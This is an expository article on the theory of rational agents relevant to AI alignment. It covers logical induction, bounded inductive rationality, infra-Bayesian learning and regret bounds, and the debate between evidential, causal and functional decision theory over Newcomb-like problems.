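For the 16th digit, B's rule calls for buying 2.7 shares at 23 cents, but B can only afford 1.3. Once B is bankrupt, the price drops to 10 cents, where A has no reason to trade. B's money would have lasted longer if one of the digits had been a 7, but B loses money on average when it buys at any price above 10 cents.

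### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from this one criterion, mostly by showing that if a property failed, some efficient trader could get rich. For example, if the price of a sentence kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60 and back, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must converge. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction.

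A reasoner could get the theorems right in the limit just by waiting for the proofs, but a logical inductor can learn a pattern long before the proofs arrive. Suppose a fast program writes out one sentence for each day, all of them theorems, but with longer and longer proofs. The price of the nth sentence on day n then tends to $1, however far off its proof may be. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who begins to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough earlier ones.

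Market prices also come to reflect statistical patterns. For example, consider a sequence of digits of π so distant that nobody can compute them in time. If no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out a subsequence in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten, then the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 10 cents. This happens on the main schedule, one digit per day, while the digits are still unknown. The total price of each digit's ten possible values also approaches $1.

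Logical inductors are calibrated too, in the sense that about 80% of the sentences they price near 80 cents turn out true, provided that this frequency converges. It may not when sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a single unpredictable digit decides whether a whole cluster is true or false. The right price for each sentence is 50 cents, but a reasoner that assigns it will often look badly calibrated, because the latest cluster outweighs all the earlier ones.

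Sentences can also be about the market itself. For each n, one such sentence is "on day n, the price of this sentence will be below 80 cents". As n grows, the price of the nth sentence on day n converges to 80 cents, and gets so close that no efficient trader can reliably predict whether it will be below. Logical inductors also learn to trust their future beliefs. Roughly, conditional on later giving φ a probability above 95%, an inductor now gives φ a probability of at least about 95%. The exact theorem replaces the sharp cut-off at 95% with a gradual one, because self-referring sentences would make the sharp version false. By Löb's theorem, a reasoner that relies on proof alone can't trust itself in a comparable way.

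Logical induction is also linked to Solomonoff induction. If the language includes symbols for observations that the axioms don't constrain, the limiting prices give every finite sequence of observations at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's ξ gives it. One method can therefore cover uncertainty about both the world and mathematics.

### Limits of the theory

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It finds prices by brute-force search, so it may have to test a great many lists of prices. To test each list, it checks every combination of truth values for the sentences in the day's orders. For 100 sentences, that is 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30.

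The guarantees also hold only in the long run, and the known bounds on how long convergence takes are poor. If we set every price in a logical inductor to zero on the 23rd day, it is still a logical inductor, because changing prices on finitely many days can't make a market exploitable. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that any particular price on any particular day is accurate, such as a price for the 87,653rd digit. This is a serious weakness in a theory meant to help people trust a machine, although the criterion still defines what a faster method would approximate.

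No computable method can have every desirable property. For instance, a reasoner that has seen every instance of a general claim confirmed should arguably become certain of the claim, but Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable reasoner can do this and also have consistent beliefs in the limit. A logical inductor for arithmetic learns to expect no contradiction in proofs up to lengths that grow as fast as any computable function, but its probability that arithmetic is consistent never converges to 1.

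The limiting prices are not computable either, even though each day's prices are. A program that computed them could tell theorems, whose limit is 1, from all other sentences, whose limit is lower, and no program can do that for arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows more generally that various natural ways of assigning probabilities to the sentences of a language that includes arithmetic produce probabilities that arithmetic cannot even define. Under the most natural weakening of the paper's assumptions, arithmetic can define the probabilities, but no program can compute them.

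### From belief to choice

A logical inductor forms beliefs and does not act. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) explain in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that we can't turn it into an agent just by using its prices as probabilities and taking the action with the highest expected utility, because it is hard to say what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. For example, a bet on what the robot would find at the bridge is void on every night that the robot goes the long way, so a bad price that keeps it off the bridge may never lose any trader money. The robot could choose at random now and then, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require that.

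Oesterheld and colleagues instead propose a criterion for choices. Their agent faces a series of decision problems, picks one option in each, and gets a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define what reward the other options would have given. In one problem, the first option gives a reward equal to the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1, and the second gives 0.6 for certain. Under standard decision theory, the agent should compute the digit, which is likely infeasible. If such digits are unpredictable in practice, it is sensible to take the 0.6. They want the agent to learn this from many similar problems, but don't expect it to know this from the start.

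Each time it chooses, the agent also estimates the reward it will get. It compares itself with a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions. Its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. And if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have good evidence for rejecting it. The evidence comes from tests, which are rounds in which the agent does what the hypothesis recommends:

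record = Σ (reward − promise), summed over the tests so far

If the agent rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, its record must fall without limit over those rejections.

Suppose that in every round the agent chooses between a new distant binary digit of π and a sure amount x, which varies. One hypothesis always recommends the sure amount and promises exactly x. Its record stays at 0, so from some point on the agent's estimate must be at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. Since the digits average 0.5, its record rises as the agent tests it, so the agent's estimate must also be at least 0.49. The same goes for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. The agent must therefore estimate at least 0.5 or x, whichever is larger, and because it can't overestimate, it must also earn that much on average. If it can't predict the digits, it can earn that much only by taking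 the digit when x is below 0.5 and the sure amount when x is above 0.5, except in a fraction of rounds that shrinks to zero.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder makes the agent's choice, pays its bid and collects the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 from a digit loses 0.4 on average each time it wins, so it soon runs out of money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, which adds up to infinity over time, so it always gets another chance. The total allowance paid out per round shrinks towards zero. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, outside trivial cases, no BRIA can run within the same time limit as all the hypotheses it covers.

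The criterion also works where the environment contains a copy of the agent's program, like the bridge keeper's copy of the robot. Suppose the first option gives a reward of 0.5, and the second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this very problem, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knew every logical fact would know its own choice, and so could not choose optimally. If it were going to take the first option, the second would be worth 1, and if it were going to take the second, the second would be worth 0, which is less than 0.5. A BRIA learns to take the first option in almost every round, because the hypothesis that promises 0.5 is always right, while the second option gives 0 whenever the agent takes it.

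The theory also applies to games, because other players can predict an agent too. Suppose two BRIAs play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, each learning to maximise only its reward in the current round. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself, some pair of BRIAs converges arbitrarily close to that pattern. In the game from the first section, each player can guarantee itself 1, so mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3, is one such pattern. By contrast, learners that minimise regret, their shortfall against the best policy in a comparison class, necessarily end up defecting. The proof constructs a suitable pair of BRIAs for each pattern, so it doesn't show that two BRIAs built separately would cooperate.

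Logical induction has a more direct use in games between programs that can read each other's code. An agent that cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate has no estimate of how likely that is until it finds a proof. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests assigning a probability to the sentence "the opponent cooperates", which the agent can update while it searches.

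## Infra-Bayesianism: learning when no hypothesis is exactly true

A logical inductor's beliefs are guaranteed to become good only in the long run, and nobody has a useful limit on how long that takes. Vanessa Kosoy, of the Technion's mathematics faculty, wants guarantees that apply after a definite number of decisions. In her research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, she judges an agent by the limit she can prove on its losses while it learns, and studies which assumptions about the world such a proof needs. The usual assumption is realizability, which means that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, replaces realizability with a weaker assumption.

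### Measuring an agent by its regret

The simplest setting is a multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. In each round the agent chooses an arm and receives a reward. Its regret after T rounds is

regret = T × (expected reward of the best arm) − (expected total reward of the agent)

If each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution, good algorithms keep regret over T rounds to roughly √T times a factor that depends on the number of arms. With 100 times as many rounds, total regret grows about tenfold, so the average regret per round falls to about a tenth. Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), reviews these results and the proof that no algorithm can improve on √T in general.

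Some assumption is unavoidable, as shown by the earlier example of a bridge that might end all the robot's future rewards. Staying away loses 3 a night if the bridge is open and safe, while trying it even once loses 7 a night from then on if it isn't. No policy keeps regret small in both cases. Bandit problems rule out such traps because every round starts afresh, but fixed distributions are still a strong assumption.

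In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) relate this to alignment, which they see as fundamentally a learning problem in which AI systems act for users whose goals they know only partly, in a world with other agents that may be just as complex. Realizability is least plausible in such a world. Kosoy's overview of her programme, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), outlines a hypothetical protocol by which an AI system would learn its user's values and act on them.

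One alternative is to assume nothing about the environment and aim to do nearly as well as the best policy on a given list. This works for short lists, but Kosoy and Pathak point out that regret grows with the square root of the list's length, and that there are impossibility results for infinite lists.

### The worst case over a set of probabilities

Kosoy and Appel, writing online as Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, proposed a different remedy. Their agent's hypothesis is a set K of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent rates each policy by the lowest expected utility it has under any distribution in the set, and chooses the policy with the highest rating:

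policy = arg max_π min_{P in K} E_P[U | π]

Here π is a policy and E_P[U | π] is its expected utility if P is the true distribution.

Suppose an agent must choose between a bet that pays 10 if a ball is red and nothing otherwise, and a bet that pays 4 for certain. The agent knows only that the chance of red is between 0.3 and 0.5, so the bet on red is worth between 3 and 5 on average. The agent judges the bet by its worst case, 3, and takes the certain 4. A Bayesian who puts the chance of red at 0.45 values the same bet at 4.5 and takes it. On average, the cautious agent earns 0.5 less per bet than the Bayesian if the chance is 0.45, but 1 more if it is 0.3.

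A second bet pays 10 if the ball is not red. Its lowest expected payoff is 5, when the chance of red is 0.5. The agent values the two bets separately at 3 and 5, although together they pay 10 for certain. A Bayesian's two values would always add up to 10, but the infra-Bayesian's add up to 8 because the worst distribution for one bet is the best for the other.

People often behave in a similar way. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, which Kosoy uses as an illustration, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture. Subjects usually value a bet on red and a bet on black equally within each urn, but pay less for either colour from the unknown urn. No single probability explains this, but a range from 0.4 to 0.6 does if each bet is valued by its worst case, since a $100 bet is then worth $50 from the known urn and $40 from the unknown one.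 Tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on raises the worst case to $50, because the agent then wins half the time whatever the urn contains, whereas a Bayesian never gains by randomising in such a decision.

These ideas predate infra-Bayesianism. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the same rule, which they called maxmin expected utility, from axioms about preferences. Researchers in imprecise probability had long studied closed, convex sets of distributions under the name "credal sets". Mathematically, the agent plays a game against an opponent who picks the distribution, but Kosoy stresses that the opponent only represents caution about uncertainty that nobody can quantify, known as Knightian uncertainty. Infra-Bayesianism adds a theory of how such an agent should update and learn over time, including in environments that predict its policy.

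### Hypotheses about part of the world

A set of distributions can describe some features of the world exactly and leave the rest open. For example, the robot might have a hypothesis that the bridge is open on even nights, with no restriction on odd nights. The corresponding set contains every distribution in which the bridge is certain to be open on even nights. In the worst case, the bridge is closed on every odd night, so the robot crosses on even nights, goes the long way on odd nights, and averages 8.5.

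A Bayesian would also need probabilities for the odd nights. If the bridge keeper from the earlier example controls the bridge on those nights and always does the opposite of what the robot predicts, any probabilities the robot can compute will be wrong. The partial hypothesis is true whatever the keeper does. Infra-Bayesianism still assumes that one of the agent's hypotheses is true, but that hypothesis doesn't have to describe the world completely.

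Kosoy gives the example of a city that sets its traffic lights every day. Residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema. A hypothesis fixes the expected total number of trips, but not how they divide between the two destinations. That depends on the weather, the films and the lights. The division has no fixed distribution, so ordinary bandit methods don't apply. Methods for changing environments fail too, because there are infinitely many light settings and drivers might abruptly switch destinations when a light's duration passes some threshold. An infra-Bayesian learner can estimate the total and choose the settings that minimise waiting times under the worst division.

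The agent can also use ordinary probabilities where it has them. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of combining hypotheses. Suppose the ball might come from an urn that is exactly half red, where the bet on red is worth 5, or from the urn where the chance of red is between 0.3 and 0.5 and the bet is worth 3 in the worst case. If the agent considers the urns equally likely, it averages these values and gets 4. If it has no basis for assigning probabilities to the urns, it merges their sets of possible chances and takes the worst case, which is 3.

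### Updating without abandoning the plan

Applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set, the obvious way to learn from an observation, can make an agent abandon a good plan for no good reason.

Suppose an urn contains four red balls and six that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. If the ball drawn is yellow, the agent gets 10. If it isn't, the agent learns this and bets on red or blue, winning 10 if it is right. Before the draw, the plan to bet on blue is worth 6 whatever the mixture, because it wins with any blue or yellow ball. The plan to bet on red is worth only 4 if there are no yellow balls, so the agent should plan to bet on blue.

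The agent then learns that the ball is not yellow. After Bayes' rule, the chance of red ranges from 0.4, if all six other balls are blue, to 1, if none are. The worst-case expected payoff is now 4 for red and 0 for blue, so the agent switches to red. But it knew in advance that it might learn this, and a policy of switching guarantees an expected payoff of only 4, while staying with blue guarantees 6.

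The infra-Bayesian update avoids the problem by keeping a record of what the agent would have received in the cases that the observation ruled out. Each member of the set consists of weights for the remaining possibilities and a number called the offset. In outline, Aryal and colleagues give the update as:

new weights = old weights of the possibilities that fit the observation

new offset = old offset + expected utility from the possibilities ruled out

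The table applies this to the two extreme mixtures, after the agent learns that the ball is not yellow.

| Other six balls | Weight of red | Weight of blue | Offset | Value of betting on red | Value of betting on blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all blue | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| all yellow | 0.4 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 6 |

The worst case is 4 for red and 6 for blue, so the agent keeps to its plan. The general method ends with a rescaling, which doesn't affect the choice. If the set contains only one distribution, the offset adds the same amount to every option, and the method reduces to Bayes' rule. Otherwise the update depends on the agent's utilities as well as its evidence, so beliefs and goals are no longer fully separate. Later work by Gilboa and Schmeidler includes a version of the rule, but infra-Bayesianism makes it part of a theory of learning.

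Because the agent rates whole policies, its hypotheses can also cover environments that respond to its policy. For example, a keeper might read the robot's program and close the bridge only on nights when the robot is about to come. A robot that goes the long way sees an open bridge every night and might conclude that crossing is worth 10. An agent that compares policies would rate "always try the bridge" at 2 and "always go the long way" at 7. Diffractor and Vanessa see infra-Bayesianism as a natural way to implement updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it saw any evidence. Newcomb's problem, which the next section describes, is the best-known case of an environment that responds to the agent's policy.

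### How fast such an agent can learn

Under infra-Bayesianism, the benchmark for regret is the best reward that an agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis but not which distribution nature would choose each time:

regret = T × max_x min_{P in H(x)} E_P[reward] − (expected total reward of the agent)

Here x is an arm and H(x) is the set of distributions that the true hypothesis H allows for that arm. Nature may choose a different distribution from H(x) in every round, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. A regret bound has to hold whatever nature chooses.

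Kosoy's thesis gives an algorithm for this problem. The algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data and picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward. It then plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome rules out a good part of the set. If the rewards fall short of the guarantee, the outcomes count against the hypothesis. The agent is optimistic about which hypothesis is true, but assumes the worst within that hypothesis.

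The proof requires each hypothesis to restrict only the average outcome of an arm, and to do so through linear equations. The hypotheses must also belong to a family with finitely many parameters, and the reward must be a convex function of the outcome that doesn't change too abruptly. Regret is then at most

Õ(R × (1/S) × D_Z² × D_W^(5/6) × √T + D_Z² × C)

where Õ means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. D_Z is the number of parameters, D_W the number of equations, C the range of possible rewards, and R a measure of how the family is scaled. S measures the angle at which the allowed average outcomes meet the edge of the possible ones. If they only graze the edge, a tiny error in the equations can greatly change which outcomes are allowed, so S is small and the bound large. The number of arms doesn't appear, so there can be infinitely many. When a clear gap separates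 good arms from bad ones, regret grows only with the logarithm of T.

Equations are much easier to learn than inequalities. Kosoy shows that for one family of inequalities in D dimensions, regret must grow at least as fast as T^((D−3)/(D−1)). In 21 dimensions this is T^0.9, which is close to the linear growth in regret of an agent that doesn't learn.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory to tasks with several steps by treating the choice of a policy for the whole task as a single decision. It defines a quantity that measures how much reward an agent may have to give up while it can't yet distinguish between its hypotheses. If this quantity shrinks too slowly as the agent's estimates improve, no algorithm can keep regret below T^c for any fixed c < 1. If it shrinks fast enough and the agent can estimate outcomes well, the paper's algorithm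 achieves such a bound.

The estimates come from a prediction market, an idea partly inspired by logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions contradict it. A pessimistic bettor profits if the market overestimates rewards. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can then profit reliably, so the market can't keep contradicting a true hypothesis or overestimating rewards.

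For bandits with linear equations, Appel and Kosoy reduce the factor D_Z² to D_Z. For tasks with H steps, A actions and S states (a new use of S), they prove a bound of Õ(H√(S³AT)) over T repetitions, given a limit on total reward. The best earlier bound grew with T^(2/3), which is 10,000 after a million repetitions, while √T is 1,000. However, the new bound grows faster with the number of states.

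Neither result guarantees that the algorithm runs in a reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak provide the first such guarantee, for a special case in which the arms and outcomes each form a ball and the reward is linear. Regret is again about √T, the best possible rate, and the computing time grows polynomially. They report that they proved a T^(2/3) bound mostly by themselves, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, given their notes, improved it to √T. Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, so the changed versions almost certainly have no efficient algorithm.

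| Arms | Outcomes | Equations | Efficient learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ball | ball | linear | yes |
| simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent) | ball | linear | yes |
| general polytope | ball | linear | NP-hard |
| ball | simplex | linear | NP-hard |
| ball | ball | also multiply arms by outcomes | NP-hard |

The hard cases include the simplex, which is the set of possible probabilities for a finite list of outcomes. The theory is therefore intractable for one of the most natural kinds of problem, at least when the problem is large. In each of the hard cases in the table, finding the best arm is NP-hard, even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard.

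### Objections

Appel and Kosoy argue that an agent that always prepares for the worst will still take advantage of a friendly environment if it has low regret. Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses: that the chance of an open bridge is at least 30% every night, and that it is at least 90%. The bridge is worth at least 4.4 under the weaker hypothesis and at least 9.2 under the stronger one. If the chance is in fact 90%, both hypotheses are true, and the robot must eventually average about 9.2 to have low regret.

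This reply works only if the stronger hypothesis is on the robot's list. With the weaker hypothesis alone, the robot could go the long way forever, earn 7 a night, and have no regret. Similarly, suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma has no hypothesis that restricts what the other player does. By defecting, it guarantees itself 1 point a round, which is enough for it to have no regret, although mutual cooperation would give it 3. Kosoy acknowledges that her notion of regret is weaker than the usual one. How cautious the agent is in practice therefore depends on how much its hypotheses specify.

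The original problem may also be less serious than it looks. An agent can't simulate a world more complex than itself, but Pathak has questioned when learning requires an exact simulation. The robot could learn that the bridge is usually open without modeling the keeper's mind. Partial hypotheses can express such limited knowledge precisely, but a Bayesian with a slightly false model may often do just as well. The case for infra-Bayesianism is stronger when the environment can exploit errors in the agent's model, as the keeper does.

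The mathematics has been another obstacle. Diffractor and Vanessa no longer recommend their own posts as an introduction, because the notation is obsolete and they didn't write the posts to teach. They refer readers to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which begins with ordinary reinforcement learning and generalises it. The central rule is simple enough to apply by hand, as in the examples above, so much of the difficulty lies in the proofs about updating and learning.

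The objection that infra-Bayesianism is far removed from trained neural networks is harder to answer. Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. Their program handles problems with a few possible outcomes and no lasting state, and it stores each set of distributions as a list of its corner points. It had lower worst-case regret than standard learners in an environment with Knightian uncertainty, and it found the best policy in Newcomb's problem. These tests show that the theory can be implemented on a small scale, but not that a neural network trained by current methods would come to reason this way. The regret bounds also apply only to algorithms designed to meet them.

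## How a rational agent should choose

A bridge keeper who has read the robot's program can open or close the bridge before the robot sets out. The robot's choice of route is then correlated with the bridge's state but doesn't cause it. Decision theorists disagree about whether a rational agent should act on such a correlation, and much of the argument concerns a puzzle the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

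### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor with a good record has already put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. The contents can no longer change.

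Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent treats its own action as evidence about the boxes. Suppose the predictor is right with probability q, whatever the agent chooses, and count each dollar as one unit of utility. The expected utilities are

one box: q × 1,000,000

both boxes: (1 − q) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking one box has the higher expected value when 2q × 1,000,000 is more than 1,001,000, so an EDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind whenever the predictor's accuracy, q, is above 50.05%. At 99% accuracy, the expected value is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

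Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent counts only what its action would bring about. Let p be the probability it gives to box B being full before it chooses. Its action can't affect p, so the expected utilities are

one box: p × 1,000,000

both boxes: p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, and the predictor's accuracy does not affect the calculation. But a good predictor foresees this choice and leaves box B empty, so the CDT agent usually gets $1,000 and the EDT agent $1 million. Causal decision theorists do not think this refutes CDT. James Joyce, one of its best-known defenders, argued in 1999 that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that a rational agent does the best it can given what the boxes already contain.

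### How an outcome can depend on an action

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed a third theory, FDT. All three theories tell the agent to maximise expected utility, and they differ only in the probability they use:

EDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

CDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

FDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(f(x) = a)) × U(o)

Here a is an action, o an outcome, x what the agent has observed, and f the mathematical function the agent's decision procedure computes. P(o | a) is the probability of o given the news that the agent does a. The "do" operator, from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, sets a variable to a chosen value and lets only the things that depend on that variable change with it.

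The difference between news and causes shows up in everyday choices too. Someone who picks up a $1 bill and leaves a $100 bill behind probably has a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who pays $1,000 for $1 bills, so learning that she took the $1 might be good news. But if she had taken the $1 instead of the $100 and nothing else changed, she would be $99 poorer.

FDT applies "do" to the function instead of the physical act. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators. If both add 6288 and 1048, both will show 7336, although neither affects the other. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent is like the second calculator. Setting the function's output to "one box" changes the agent's action and, with 99% probability, the prediction, so FDT gives the same expected values as EDT: $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

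To evaluate taking both boxes, an FDT agent has to suppose that its function returned "both boxes", and under that supposition box B is probably empty. The agent therefore shouldn't take both, even though it is almost sure that it will take one box and that box B is full.

In the EDT and CDT formulas, P already accounts for everything the agent has seen, whereas in the FDT formula the observation x only determines which output of the function the agent is setting. This difference matters if box B is transparent too, and the predictor fills it if she expects the agent to take only box B on seeing it full. EDT and CDT agents who see the million take both boxes, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. The predictor foresees this, so they nearly always find box B empty. An EDT agent would even pay not to see inside it. Among agents that take the $1,000 whenever box B is empty, an FDT agent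 that takes only box B when it is full averages $990,010, while an agent that takes both averages $11,000.

A close relative, updateless decision theory, goes back to Wei Dai in 2009. Its agent chooses a whole policy π by the beliefs it held before observing anything. In the same notation, this is roughly

EU(π) = Σ P(o | do(f = π)) × U(o)

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020, *Journal of Philosophy*) describes FDT as a generalisation of Dai's theory. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies, though as far as they can tell, it gives different answers only when several agents are involved. Nobody has worked out how updateless reasoning should apply to logical uncertainty, and Demski and Garrabrant list this as an open problem. An agent can set aside its observation that a box is full, but it is much less clear what it would mean to set aside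 a calculation it has already done.

### A lesion and two letters

The smoking lesion problem resembles Newcomb's problem but has no predictor. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also causes a fatal cancer in 99% of those who have it. Only 1% of other people get the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. If smoking is a reliable sign of the lesion, refraining is worth $990,000 under EDT and smoking is worth $11,000, so an EDT agent refrains. A CDT agent smokes, because that adds $1,000 whether or not it has the lesion. An FDT agent also smokes, because the lesion contains no model of the agent's decision procedure and so stays the same when the agent supposes that the procedure has a different output.

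The smoking case is weaker evidence against EDT than it seems. According to the "tickle defence" of the philosopher Ellery Eells, an agent that notices its own craving already has the bad news, and lighting a cigarette adds no further evidence. A drawback of this defence is that similar reasoning can lead an EDT agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares also object that nobody would smoke in a population of EDT agents, so the correlation that deters the agent would not exist. They call the smoking problem badly confused and recommend that philosophers give it up.

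In their substitute, a homeowner hears a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who knows the truth and never lies will send her a letter, which asks for $1,000, only if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. The letter explains all this. An EDT agent pays because, given the letter, the house is sound if she pays and infested if she refuses. The tickle defence doesn't help here, since the agent can know its own mind perfectly and still pay. But paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites. If 1% of houses have them, homeowners who would refuse lose $10,000 on average, and homeowners who would pay lose $10,990. CDT and FDT agents both refuse.

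CDT and FDT give different answers about a second kind of blackmail. A blackmailer has written a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each, unless the victim sends her $1,000. She can't stop the program herself once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. When her letter arrives, EDT and CDT agents pay because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. An FDT agent refuses, because if its function returned "refuse" for this letter, the blackmailer would almost certainly never have sent it. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse. Refusers then lose $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 that payers lose. With an error rate above 0.1%, an FDT agent would pay too.

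| Problem | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box | both boxes | one box |
| Both boxes transparent, B full | both boxes | both boxes | one box |
| Smoking lesion | refrain | smoke | smoke |
| Termite letter | pay | refuse | refuse |
| Blackmail program | pay | pay | refuse |

### Supposing that a computation came out differently

Functional decision theory (FDT) is incomplete at a central step, which is evaluating the options the agent won't take. A function has only one output for a given input, so to evaluate one of these options the agent must suppose something mathematically false, and it isn't clear what else would be true in that case.

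Emmy's choice between $5 and $10, known as the five-and-ten problem, shows how badly this can go wrong. In Demski and Garrabrant's detailed version, the agent knows its own program and the rules of the situation. The program spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if the agent takes the $5, it gets x, and if it takes the $10, it gets y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, the agent takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. This design looks safe, since there should be no proof that taking the $5 gets the agent more.

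Now let S be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0".

1. If S has a proof, the agent will find it, given enough time, and take the 5.
2. The first half of S is then true, because the 5 pays 5. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the 10, and in logic an if-statement with a false condition is true.
3. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent's own proof system can establish this by going through the first two steps.
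4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S itself.
5. S is therefore provable, and the agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

Every step is valid, so the agent doesn't correct itself by thinking longer. It also never takes the 10, so it never learns that the 10 would have paid more. Demski and Garrabrant call S a spurious counterfactual.

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by assuming that the agent already has a graph of what depends on what, including which parts of the world vary with the output of its function. The "do" operation then works as it does in a causal graph. Pearl has explained how to infer the arrows of a causal graph from observation and experiment, but no one has done the same for logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Their calculations for Newcomb's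 problem are correct given the graph, but the graph itself is controversial.

### Objections to FDT

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, which rejected it. He later explained his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where he doubts that the missing step can be supplied. Mathematicians do suppose false things, such as that there is a largest prime, but they do it to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. By that reasoning, if FDT recommended two boxes, box B would be empty and would also hold a million. Avoiding this result would need a different model that specifies which mathematical facts stay fixed, and Schwarz knows of no good one.

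Schwarz also thinks FDT's advice is "insane" in some cases. Suppose a blackmailer who predicts very reliably, but not perfectly, who will pay demands a single dollar to keep a secret that would ruin you, and you will never face this situation again. An FDT agent refuses to pay because agents who refuse rarely receive such demands. Schwarz replies that you have already received one, so avoiding it is no longer an option. In another example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, which he considers worse than being miserable. FDT therefore tells him to have children, and he ends up with a worse life than a CDT agent.

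William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* contains the most discussed example. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one holds a bomb that will burn you to death. The right one is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box because a simulation of you chose the right one, and she wrote a note explaining this. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict you again. An FDT agent takes the left box. If its decision function returned "left", the predictor would almost certainly have put no bomb there, so "left" saves $100 at a 10^(−24) risk of death. This is worthwhile unless the death is as bad as losing 10^26 dollars. MacAskill objects that an agent that knows exactly what each action will lead to should choose the one with the better result.

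Defenders of FDT reply that the scenario shows only the case in which the policy fails. For every agent that burns, about a trillion trillion others with the same policy save $100. One commenter on Schwarz's post similarly argues that in all his uncertain cases, FDT agents do better more often than they do worse. Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he doesn't think this is the right test. He would compare how well agents following each theory choose in a given situation, however they got into it.

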